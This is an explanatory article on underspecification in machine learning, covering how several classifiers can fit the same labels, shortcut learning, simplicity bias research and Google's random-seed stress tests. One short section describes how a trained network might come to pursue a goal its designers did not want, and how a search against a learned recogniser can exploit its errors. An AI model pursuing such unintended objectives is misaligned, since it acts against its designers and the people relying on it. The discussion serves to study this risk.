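# Underspecification of learned classifiers and the risk of unintended objectives

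## How a classifier is specified by examples

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can return many classifiers that test equally well but behave differently in use. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes, like "cat" or "not cat". For images and speech, engineers rarely write such functions by hand. They collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a program that adjusts a set of numbers until the function's outputs match the labels. Many different functions will match. Their differences usually show up as ordinary mistakes, but some AI safety researchers worry that underspecification can also give a system an unintended objective, meaning a target that the system acts to achieve and its designers did not want.

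### From one weighted sum to a network

A sigmoid unit is a simple classifier. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total $z$ through $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives a number between 0 and 1. For example, an email filter might use three yes/no features: whether the message contains a link, whether the sender is in the address book, and whether the subject line is in capitals. Suppose their weights are 0.5, −1 and 1, and the constant is −1. A stranger's message with a link and capitals gives $z = 0.5$ and an output of 0.62, which counts as spam if the cut-off is 0.5. Without the capitals, $z$ is −0.5 and the output is 0.38, so the message goes to the inbox. A layered network feeds the outputs of many such units (often with a different function in place of the sigmoid) into further units, and can represent much more complex boundaries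 between classes than one unit can.

Training finds the weights using a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as an expression that is large when the model performs badly and small when it performs well. A common choice for a sigmoid unit is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the unit gave to the correct label. Suppose a person labels the stranger's message without capitals as spam. The unit gave that label a probability of 0.38, so the loss is about 0.97.

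Gradient descent then makes a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. For this loss, it subtracts from each weight the step size times (output minus label) times the value of the feature. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on links rises from 0.5 to 0.56, the constant rises from −1 to −0.94, and the output for that message rises from 0.38 to 0.41. The other two weights do not change, because their features were absent from the example.

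After many training steps, the engineers measure held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. This measures only part of what they want, which is for the classifier to follow the intended concept (the distinction they have in mind), including on inputs they never labelled.

### Specification by statement and specification by data

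In ordinary engineering, a component is a part of a larger system that other parts rely on to do a stated job. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides the description of that job into a statement specification, which sets out what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which sets out how to check an output. Sorting a list of integers has both. Given 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, there is exactly one right answer, anyone can verify it, and a programmer working elsewhere in the system can rely on the sorting routine without reading its code.

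"Contains a cat" has no such statement at the level of pixels, which is why people use machine learning for it. The specification of a learned component consists of its training data, loss function, architecture and training procedure. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy calls the result "Software 2.0". *Wasted large language models* (2026) recounts his 2017 argument that the weights of a neural network now hold instructions that programmers used to write in code. One practical consequence, according to *A quantitative framework for evaluating architectural patterns in ML systems* (2025), is that the quality of a traditional system depends on its code, while the quality of a learned one also depends on its data and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size above).

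Most ordinary software also lacks a complete specification. Stoica and colleagues point out that developers commonly rely on unit tests that miss some paths through the code. A program can therefore pass its tests and still be wrong. But the programmer was trying to satisfy a description of the job, and that description can settle a dispute about an untested input. For a classifier, the labelled examples both define the job and check the work. When an input falls outside what they cover, there may be only the designers' intentions to consult.

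Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they actually implement, and the revealed specification is what the system does once people use it. In image classification, the design specification is to misclassify as few as possible of a given set of labelled images, which is a proxy for classifying any image correctly. The proxy can fail because the labels reward the wrong thing. For example, Amazon trained a tool for rating CVs on those of people it had already hired, and the tool gave lower ratings to CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Underspecification is a different failure that can occur even when every label is correct, because the intended concept and many other rules can all fit the labels perfectly.

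Understanding the training algorithm also does little to reveal what rule a classifier has learned. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a scenario in which builders assemble a powerful AI entirely from algorithms that humans understand. One commenter on the page expected the system's internal representations to be "reasonably transparent and known" as a result. Gradient descent can be written in one line, as above, however many weights a model has. Anyone can read the learned rule off three weights, but reading it off millions requires a separate research effort. Stoica and colleagues observe that the cause of a large model's wrong output is hard to find even with full access to its parameters.

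### Counting the rules that fit

The email filter uses three yes/no features, so it can distinguish $2^3 = 8$ kinds of message. A rule assigns spam or not-spam to each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Each labelled kind halves the number of rules that fit the labels, leaving 8 after five kinds have been labelled.

Suppose strangers' messages with links are labelled spam, with or without capitals. Strangers' messages with neither links nor capitals are labelled not spam, as are known senders' messages without links, with or without capitals. These five labels leave three kinds of message unlabelled, which three of the eight surviving rules classify as follows:

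| Unlabelled message | Rule: has a link | Rule: has a link and comes from a stranger | Rule: comes from a stranger and has a link or capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, capitals, no link | not spam | not spam | spam |
| Known sender, link, no capitals | spam | not spam | not spam |
| Known sender, link and capitals | spam | not spam | not spam |

All three sound sensible. For every unlabelled message, exactly four of the eight surviving rules give "spam" and four give "not spam", so the labels alone give no reason to prefer either answer. Restricting the architecture barely helps. A single sigmoid unit can represent only 104 of the original 256 rules, but those include seven of the eight surviving rules.

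In *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay on teaching values to an AI by example, Eliezer Yudkowsky counts the ways to classify black-and-white images that are 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. There are $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort those images into positive and negative. Singling out one of these rules from labeled examples alone would require a label for every possible image.

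Training does return a rule, often a good one, so something other than the labels must mostly determine which rule is learned. This is inductive bias, which is whatever in the learner favors one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* even describes learning as "nearly all inductive bias", on the grounds that evidence eliminates so few rules compared with the number a learner never considers.

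Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias of neural networks toward simple rules in a setting small enough to count every possible rule. With seven yes/no features there are 128 inputs and $2^{128}$ rules, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They trained networks on the labels of 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. $2^{64}$ rules fit the training labels perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The trained networks did much better when the target rule was simple, though 1,000 runs from different random starting weights ended in many different rules.

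Their explanation is that two exponential effects cancel in well-behaved networks. The number of rules grows exponentially with complexity (roughly, the length of the rule's shortest description), so nearly all rules are complicated. But the probability that a network with random weights expresses a given rule falls exponentially with that rule's complexity. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible for the networks' performance, the researchers weakened it by widening the spread of the starting weights. The altered networks still fitted their training data perfectly but did significantly worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

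This is good evidence that simplicity bias is why networks generalise at all, at least in small systems like this one. It is not evidence that the simplest rule that fits the training data is the one the designers intended. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. Shortcuts are often simple, so the same bias that helps networks generalise can also lead them to learn the wrong rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that if a very simple model does well on a problem that engineers have struggled with for decades, even on held-out data, it is probably relying on a shortcut.

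### What a held-out test guarantees

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from examples, does offer a guarantee, and its wording matters. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, sets it out as follows. Fix a class $H$ of candidate rules. Assume an unknown distribution $D$ produces every labelled example, each draw independent of the others. $H$ is learnable if some method $A$ exists such that, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, a large enough sample $S$ gives

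$$\mathrm{Prob}\left[L_D(A(S)) \le \min_{h \in H} L_D(h) + \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $L_D$ is the expected error rate on new examples from $D$. In words: with high probability, the method returns a rule almost as good as the best one in the class, on fresh examples from the same source.

The number of examples needed depends on how many rules the class contains. Suppose inputs have forty yes/no features, and each rule in the class requires "yes", requires "no" or accepts either value for each feature. The class then contains about $3^{40}$ rules. For a learner that fits all $m$ of its training examples, Mingard and colleagues cite a classic bound on the error rate, $(\ln|H| - \ln\delta)/m$, where $|H|$ is the number of rules in the class and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With a thousand examples and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the bound is 4.7 per cent. If the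 class instead contains every possible rule on forty features, the same bound requires about 16 trillion examples, some fifteen times the number of distinct inputs.

Deep networks can express nearly all rules on their inputs, so they are closer to the hopeless case in that comparison, and Sterkenburg acknowledges that the theory seems ill-equipped to explain why they generalise. A held-out test partly avoids this problem. After training, the classifier is a single fixed rule, so the law of large numbers applies to it regardless of how it was produced. If it classifies 95 per cent of 10,000 held-out images correctly, its accuracy on further images from the same source is very likely within half a percentage point of that.

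"From the same source" carries all the weight. Go back to the filter, and suppose that the three unlabelled kinds of message simply never arrive in the mailbox that supplied the examples. Then they never turn up in the held-out set either, and all eight surviving rules score 100 per cent. Install the filter in an office where colleagues send each other links all day and the rule "has a link" throws their mail away. A difference between the inputs met in training and those met in use goes by the name of distribution shift, and under it the guarantee offers nothing. The classifier may do well. The test score is just no longer a reason to expect it. (Researchers at Google later gave a formal definition of a training pipeline that leaves the choice open in this way.)

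Some weaker guarantees still hold after a shift. The forum post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* (2015), a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, describes two. In online learning, the system sees the right answer after each prediction, and for some classes of rules its total number of errors is limited even if an adversary picks the inputs. However, one of those errors could still occur on the most important decision. In active learning, the system looks for an input on which the surviving rules disagree and asks a person for the label. For the email filter, three questions would be enough to identify the right rule. The method is slow when each wrong rule differs from the right one on a different single input, because each question then eliminates at most one wrong rule.

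### The tank detector, a legend

AI researchers have long illustrated this failure with a story. In Yudkowsky's version, US Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network also correctly classifies all of another 100 photographs that the researchers held back for testing. But when the Pentagon runs its own tests, the network does no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks. The held-out photographs had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

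Yudkowsky presents this as a parable and says he never found an original source. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman traced the story back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend" and cite no source. In their version, the photographs of tanks were the sunny ones. The fullest search, Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects dozens of versions. They disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the telltale feature, which is clouds in some and the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed in others.

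Two real events may lie behind the tank story. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky about a talk he had attended in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks in pictures. Fredkin had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N.C. Randall, built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Branwen guesses that Fredkin was commenting on this project and that, over the years, his question came to be retold as a finding. The match is imperfect, because Fredkin remembered a trained "random net", whereas Kanal's group set most of their weights by statistical estimation. If Branwen is right, Fredkin's suspicion was probably unfounded, because the group's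 preliminary studies used an image-processing step that removes overall brightness.

Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely brighten, darken and crop their training images at random, and they start from networks already trained on large, varied collections, so a detector that responded only to brightness would be unlikely to reach the field. This argument is persuasive for brightness but much less so for shortcuts that survive such image changes. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, has a documented source, but the researchers built that bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Finding out how often shortcuts arise by accident requires experiments, because the legend provides no evidence about it.

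### Three meanings of "unintended objective"

People use the phrase for quite different situations, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

Writers sometimes use "unintended objective" to mean that a classifier tracks the wrong feature, like the tank detector in the legend that tracked the weather. "Objective" is a loose word for this, because the classifier only outputs a label. Any harm comes through the people or machines that act on the label.

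Sometimes another system optimises the classifier's output. Yudkowsky's essay criticises a proposal of this type, in which a learned recogniser of human happiness would supply a more powerful machine with its values. The optimisation itself causes a distribution shift, because a system that searches for the highest-scoring inputs will tend to find ones unlike any in the training set, including some that score high but don't fit the intended concept. An error on one input in a billion would hardly matter if inputs arrived at random, but it matters a great deal when a search can find that input and nothing steers the search away from it.

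The term "unintended objective" sometimes refers to a goal that the network itself comes to pursue. Such a network chooses actions and stays competent in new situations, but uses that competence to bring about something its designers did not want. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a classifier makes errors, and it needs a different kind of evidence. A sigmoid unit with three weights plainly has no goals. It is harder to say whether training could produce a goal inside a large network that only outputs labels.

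The first five of the eight cases concern classifiers that may track the wrong feature, beginning with a single sigmoid unit and two cues that always agree. The next two, a smile recogniser and a vault monitor, add a second system that acts on the classifier's output. The last case, agents trained to fetch a coin, raises the question of goals inside the network.

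## A sigmoid unit trained on two cues that always agree

Suppose a sigmoid unit has to distinguish cows from camels in photographs, using two numbers for each photograph. The first describes the animal's shape and is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The second describes the background and is +3 for grass and −3 for sand. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. If the label $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, each training input is $y(1, 3)$. The designers want the unit to classify by shape, but shape and background agree in every training photograph.

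### How training divides the weight

The unit has two weights, $w_1$ for shape and $w_2$ for background, and for simplicity no constant. Its output is the probability that the animal is a cow. For a training cow the score is $w_1 + 3w_2$, and for a training camel it is minus that, so every training example gives its correct label the same probability. The loss is the same as for the email filter, and its usual name is the logistic loss:

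$$\text{loss} = \ln(1 + e^{-s}), \qquad s = w_1 + 3w_2$$

The weights enter only through the sum $s$, so all pairs of weights with the same sum fit the data equally well. They can still disagree about a cow on sand, which is the input $(1, -3)$. Here are four pairs with a sum of 5:

| Shape weight | Background weight | Probability of the correct label in training | Output for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
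| 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.993 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Held-out photographs from the same source also have the form $y(1, 3)$, so all four units score 100 per cent on them.

Gradient descent starting from zero weights produces the third row. The gradient of the loss is $-(1, 3)/(1 + e^{s})$, so each step adds a positive multiple of $(1, 3)$ to the weights, which therefore stay on the line $w_2 = 3w_1$. On that line, $s = 10w_1$. With a step size of 0.1, $s$ reaches 5 after about 150 steps, when the weights are 0.5 and 1.5. A cow on sand then scores $0.5 - 4.5 = -4$, and the unit gives it a probability of 0.018 of being a cow.

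The background cue is three times as large as the other cue, so the gradient on its weight is also three times as large. The unit then multiplies that weight by three when it computes a score. The background therefore supplies nine tenths of every training score.

If the engineers had recorded the background as ±1/3 instead of ±3, the photographs and labels would be the same, but gradient descent would move along $(1, 1/3)$ and reach a score of 5 at weights of 4.5 and 1.5. A cow on sand would then score $4.5 - 0.5 = 4$, giving an output of 0.982. For a background cue of size $B$, this score is $5(1 - B^2)/(1 + B^2)$, which changes sign at $B = 1$, so the scale used to record the background determines which concept the unit learns.

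Starting from random weights changes this only a little. Training never alters the quantity $d = 3w_1 - w_2$, because every step is along $(1, 3)$. With the background back at ±3, the score for a cow on sand is $-0.8s + 0.6d$, so at $s = 5$ the unit classifies the cow correctly only if $d$ started above 6.7. If each starting weight comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 2 per cent of starting points qualify. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically none do. Large networks trained from different random weights can differ much more, as researchers at Google later found. In deep networks, though, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that the randomness and finite size of training steps can erase some traces of the starting point.

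### One conflicting photograph in a hundred

Perfect agreement between cues is an extreme case, so let 1 per cent of the photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Shape is now the only cue that classifies every photograph correctly. But the first step from zero barely changes, and points along $(1, 3 \times 0.99 - 3 \times 0.01)$, or $(1, 2.94)$. After 150 steps of size 0.1, the output for a cow on sand is still about 0.04. The unit needs roughly 1,500 steps to start classifying such cows correctly.

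If training continues forever on a dataset that some weighted sum classifies perfectly, the weights grow without limit because the loss never reaches exactly zero. Only the direction of the weights matters for classification. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that keeps the nearest training example as far away as possible. It is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Neither the margin nor the length of the weights appears in the loss, so researchers call this preference an implicit bias of the algorithm.

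This happens because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-\text{score}}$, where the score is positive when the example is classified correctly. As the weights grow, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the gradient, and the weights end up as a combination of those examples alone. The theorem holds for any starting weights if the steps are small enough and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.

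For the cows and camels, the conditions are $w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$ and $w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1$. Adding them gives $w_1 \ge 1$, so the shortest solution is $(1, 0)$, which ignores the background. Without any conflicting photographs, only the first condition applies and the shortest solution is $(0.1, 0.3)$, so endless training would leave the unit on the same line as before. A single conflicting photograph in a million would change the direction of the limit from $(1, 3)$ to $(1, 0)$, but would hardly change the first training step.

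Soudry and colleagues also proved that the direction converges extremely slowly. Over $t$ steps, the loss falls as $1/t$, but the error in the direction typically falls only as $1/\log t$. In this example, the background weight settles at $\frac{1}{6}\ln 99$, about 0.77, rather than shrinking to zero. It matters less over time only because the shape weight keeps growing.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed nearly the same example and explained where the leftover weight comes from. Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so the gradient follows the average correlation and the background weight grows. The gradients that would offset it come later, when the loss is small and progress is slow. Suppose the unit is then given a cow on sand so bright that the background cue is −30. The background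 contributes about −23 to the score, and the shape weight needs around half a trillion steps of size 0.1 to grow large enough to outweigh it.

The same team found this effect in neural networks. They took a set of images in which an added cue agreed with the label half the time, then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which boundary has the largest margin, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable when the cue changed.

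So there is a case for training long after the unit has fitted its data. In one experiment by Soudry and colleagues, an image classifier had a training error of 0.07 per cent after 400 passes through the data. Its error on held-out images fell from 9.1 per cent at that point to 8.9 per cent after 4,000 passes. The gain was small for ten times the computation, and the held-out images came from the same source as the training set.

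The choice of optimiser also affects the weights the unit learns. Soudry and colleagues showed that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, did not converge to the maximum-margin solution on a simple dataset. When the two cues always agree and both weights start at zero, Adam changes the weights by almost equal amounts. It reaches a weighted sum of 5 when both weights are 1.25, and the unit then gives a cow on sand an output of 0.076. This is still wrong, but less confident than the 0.018 from plain gradient descent.

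### Separable tasks that gradient descent gets wrong

All of this assumes that training at least finds weights that fit the data. Not every loss guarantees this, even when such weights exist and the network has no hidden units (units between the inputs and the output). Wittner and Denker (1988) called the belief that it is guaranteed a "widespread misconception" and gave two counterexamples in *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*. Both use the delta rule, which sets a target value for the output and reduces the squared distance from it.

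In the first counterexample, the output can reach the target. At one setting of the weights, many training examples hit the target exactly, but one other example is misclassified. Other weights would classify every example correctly, but they would move some of the majority's outputs above or below the target, and the squared error penalises both. With enough examples in the majority, the loss has a local minimum close to the first setting, and gradient descent that reaches it stays there with one example misclassified.

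The second counterexample requires only two training examples and a target outside the output's range. The output is $\tanh(z)$, a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1, and the target is 1.1. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a badly misclassified example has little effect on the weights. An example with a score of −6 has only about a twentieth of the effect of a correctly classified example with a score of 3. From some starting weights, the correctly classified example always has the larger effect, and the other stays misclassified.

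Wittner and Denker also gave conditions under which gradient descent must succeed on separable data. The loss must have a lower limit, never push a score in the wrong direction, and always push on a misclassified example with at least some fixed positive strength. The logistic loss meets all three, since its push on a misclassified example is always at least half its maximum strength. The counterexamples therefore count against squared error, not sigmoid units. The failure they describe is also easier to see, because a unit stuck in this way makes mistakes on its own training set, while the unit that learned to recognise grass makes none.

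### Hidden layers and simplicity bias

Wittner and Denker thought a similar guarantee was probably impossible for networks with hidden units, because a misclassified example may send almost no signal to the lower layers. In practice, large networks usually fit their training data anyway. They can also represent curved and broken boundaries, so the cues that compete for weight can differ in complexity as well as scale.

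Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of competition in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A "linear" feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut is enough. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so the boundary needs a cut between each pair of neighbouring bands.

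Their theorem concerns data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many columns of noise. Either of the first two predicts the label perfectly. The network has one hidden layer and small random starting weights. After a constant number of training steps, the network with high probability classifies new examples almost perfectly and relies almost entirely on the linear feature. The weights on the three-band feature have hardly moved from their starting values. A network with a large margin would use both features equally, so single units' tendency toward large margins does not simply carry over to networks with hidden layers.

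The researchers found the same bias in standard image classifiers. They made each image by stacking two pictures, with a handwritten 0 above a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other. All four architectures they tested learned to use only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random left the outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the four reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on the vehicle pictures alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

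The bias can even cost accuracy on data from the same source. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the linear feature could predict only 95 per cent of labels, while each of many seven-band features could predict all of them. Small networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100 per cent. With the linear feature included, they used nothing else and scored about 95 per cent, even after a search over training settings. Averaging several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because every one of them ignored the complex features. (Some later methods train a set of networks to disagree, so as to keep more than one rule.)

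These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues offer the wider claim as a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers relied on stacked pictures and coloured digits, where the features are obvious, because there was no general definition of a "feature". They supply a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks need a different definition.

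### Which features come first

Recent theory has concentrated on the order in which a network learns features. The order matters because a feature learned early can lower the loss so far that little gradient remains for the others. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, start from the observation that the loss often falls in stages, with long plateaus between sudden drops. During each plateau, the network is near a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but not at its lowest, and behaves as if it had only a few units, however many it has. It then starts using one or a few more, the loss drops, and the process repeats. On this account, a simple solution is one that needs few units.

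The factor that determines the order depends on the architecture. In networks without nonlinear units, it is the data, and the combination of inputs most strongly correlated with the output grows first. In simplified versions of the attention layers used in language models, it is the random starting weights, because growth there compounds. As a rough illustration, suppose two units each grow at a rate equal to the square of their size, starting from 0.010 and 0.009. When the first reaches 1, the second is still only about 0.08.

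Networks with large random starting weights generally do not learn in these stages, and networks of tanh units probably don't either. The theory's detailed analysis covers two-layer networks, with simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) gives a partial result for deeper networks. When a deep network leaves very small starting weights by the optimal route, a single pattern of weights comes to dominate each of its deeper layers. The dominance grows with depth, and in the sixteenth layer that pattern is at least twice as strong as any other.

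Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect the order of learning to shortcuts more directly. They use an approximation that breaks a very wide network's output into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. Applied to the cows and camels with 1 per cent of conflicts, the approximation gives two patterns. One combines shape and background in nearly the proportions $(1, 3)$ and has an eigenvalue of 9.96. The other gives shape and background opposite signs and has an eigenvalue of 0.036. Under squared error, the unit learns the first pattern nearly 280 times faster than the second.

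Slow learning of the second pattern matters because, as Lim and colleagues find, that pattern may never catch up. When examples vary within each group, as real photographs do, the shortcut that fits the largest groups still has more influence on the output after training has converged. This also happened with training methods that limit the margin, so they conclude that the drive toward large margins cannot be the only cause.

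*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, and compares networks to a method that minimises the length of a rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. In experiments on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew, in the same order as an ideal compressor. Suppose background predicts 99 per cent of labels, and the rule for shape is 1,000 bits longer. Correcting the background rule takes about 0.08 bits per photograph, so the shape rule gives the shorter total after about 12,000 photographs. If the cues never conflict, the background rule needs no corrections, and its total stays shorter however large the training set is.

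It is unclear how much of this applies to how companies now train large models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser. Gradient descent on a two-layer linear network learns the components of a task one by one, largest first, whereas the simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the smallest finish first. This might help a network learn weak but correct cues, but the paper also cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious ones.

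Researchers also disagree about whether the bias comes from the networks at all. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn the average difference between classes first and subtler statistics later. It also raises the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns are most frequent, and that simple patterns are frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. If so, the choice of training data would matter more for correcting the bias than the choice of architecture.

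### What two inputs leave out

Putting both cues on the same scale before training, as many engineers routinely do with their inputs, removes the confident error. With both cues at ±1, the weights stay equal and a cow on sand gets an output of exactly 0.5. But rescaling adds no information that shape is the cue that matters. It also requires a list of the cues, which an image classifier doesn't have because its inputs are pixels.

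An object's area in an image can act as its scale. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even if the square was the better predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than animals do, so this could help explain why classifiers rely on the background.

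Hermann and colleagues also found that purely linear models were relatively free of this bias, and that adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units introduced it. The sigmoid unit above is linear up to its final step, yet it is extremely sensitive to scale because its data are perfectly separable and many solutions are equally good. The cues in Hermann and colleagues' experiments were noisy, so no weighted sum could classify everything, and the loss had a single best pair of weights. In that case, doubling the scale of a cue halves its best weight and leaves the classifications unchanged.

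The unit in the toy example also cannot memorise exceptions, because it has only two inputs and must use shape to get a cow on sand right. A classifier with thousands of inputs can use the background for most photographs and fit the exceptions through incidental details. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this can be the maximum-margin solution, because fitting a few exceptions takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset by shape. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports the same outcome in a linear task where one feature predicts the label perfectly. The trained model used a larger-scale shortcut for most examples and overfitted to the rest. Its accuracy fell below 50 per cent when the shortcut reversed, although its training loss was around one billionth. Training for longer would not help in such tasks, because the solution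 that training converges to also depends on the shortcut.

A cue can cause trouble even when it is uncorrelated with the label. In another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, and tint was uncorrelated with animal. When every test picture was green, the network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They conclude that classifiers fail under spurious correlations through several mechanisms, and that researchers should first find out whether any single remedy could address them all.

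## Google's tests of pipelines that return different classifiers from the same data

The cow-and-camel unit learned the background because nothing in its artificial dataset favored learning the animal instead. In 2020, forty researchers, most of them at Google, tested whether the training procedures that engineers actually use leave what a classifier learns just as undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports that they do in image recognition, medicine and language.

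### The definition, and an epidemic curve

In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) apply the term "underspecified" to a whole pipeline, meaning the full procedure that people follow to train and validate a predictor. Let $F$ be the set of functions that the model can represent, and $R_P(f)$ the expected loss of a function $f$ on data from the training source $P$. Ordinary validation checks only $R_P$, so roughly speaking it passes every function in

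$$F^* = \{f \in F : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in F} R_P(g) + \epsilon\}$$

for some small $\epsilon$. An underspecified pipeline can return many members of $F^*$, and the trouble starts when they behave differently on data from elsewhere. Because validation is part of the pipeline, engineers can make a pipeline better specified by adding tests, without changing how they train.

The researchers' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. If $S$ people out of $N$ are still susceptible and $I$ are infected, then

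$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{S}{N}I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore reveal that difference and almost nothing about $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ both give growth of 0.2 a day. In the first case, infections peak at 15 per cent of the population. In the second, they peak at 30 per cent.

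When the researchers fitted this model to early data by gradient descent, the predicted epidemic depended on the parameters' initial values. More early case counts would hardly help identify the right prediction, but separately measuring how long people stay infectious would resolve the ambiguity.

### Changing only the random seed

For larger models, the team trained many copies with the same data, architecture and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal differences between classifiers that have similar held-out accuracy. Some tests measured accuracy separately for each subgroup, some used data from a new source, and others changed one detail of an input to see whether the output changed. If the seed has a large effect on the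 results of a stress test, the pipeline does not control the behaviour that the test measures.

The image experiment used fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. The team also fine-tuned copies of a larger model, BiT, which already had pretraining on 300 million images. The stress tests were corrupted versions of the ordinary test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. Mean accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, were as follows:

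| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy that did well on one corruption often did poorly on another, so a single stress test was not enough to find a generally robust copy. Pretraining on more data, as in BiT, raised accuracy on every test and narrowed the gap between ordinary and corrupted photographs. BiT's accuracy still depended on the seed, and on low-contrast photographs it varied more between seeds than ResNet-50's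 did.

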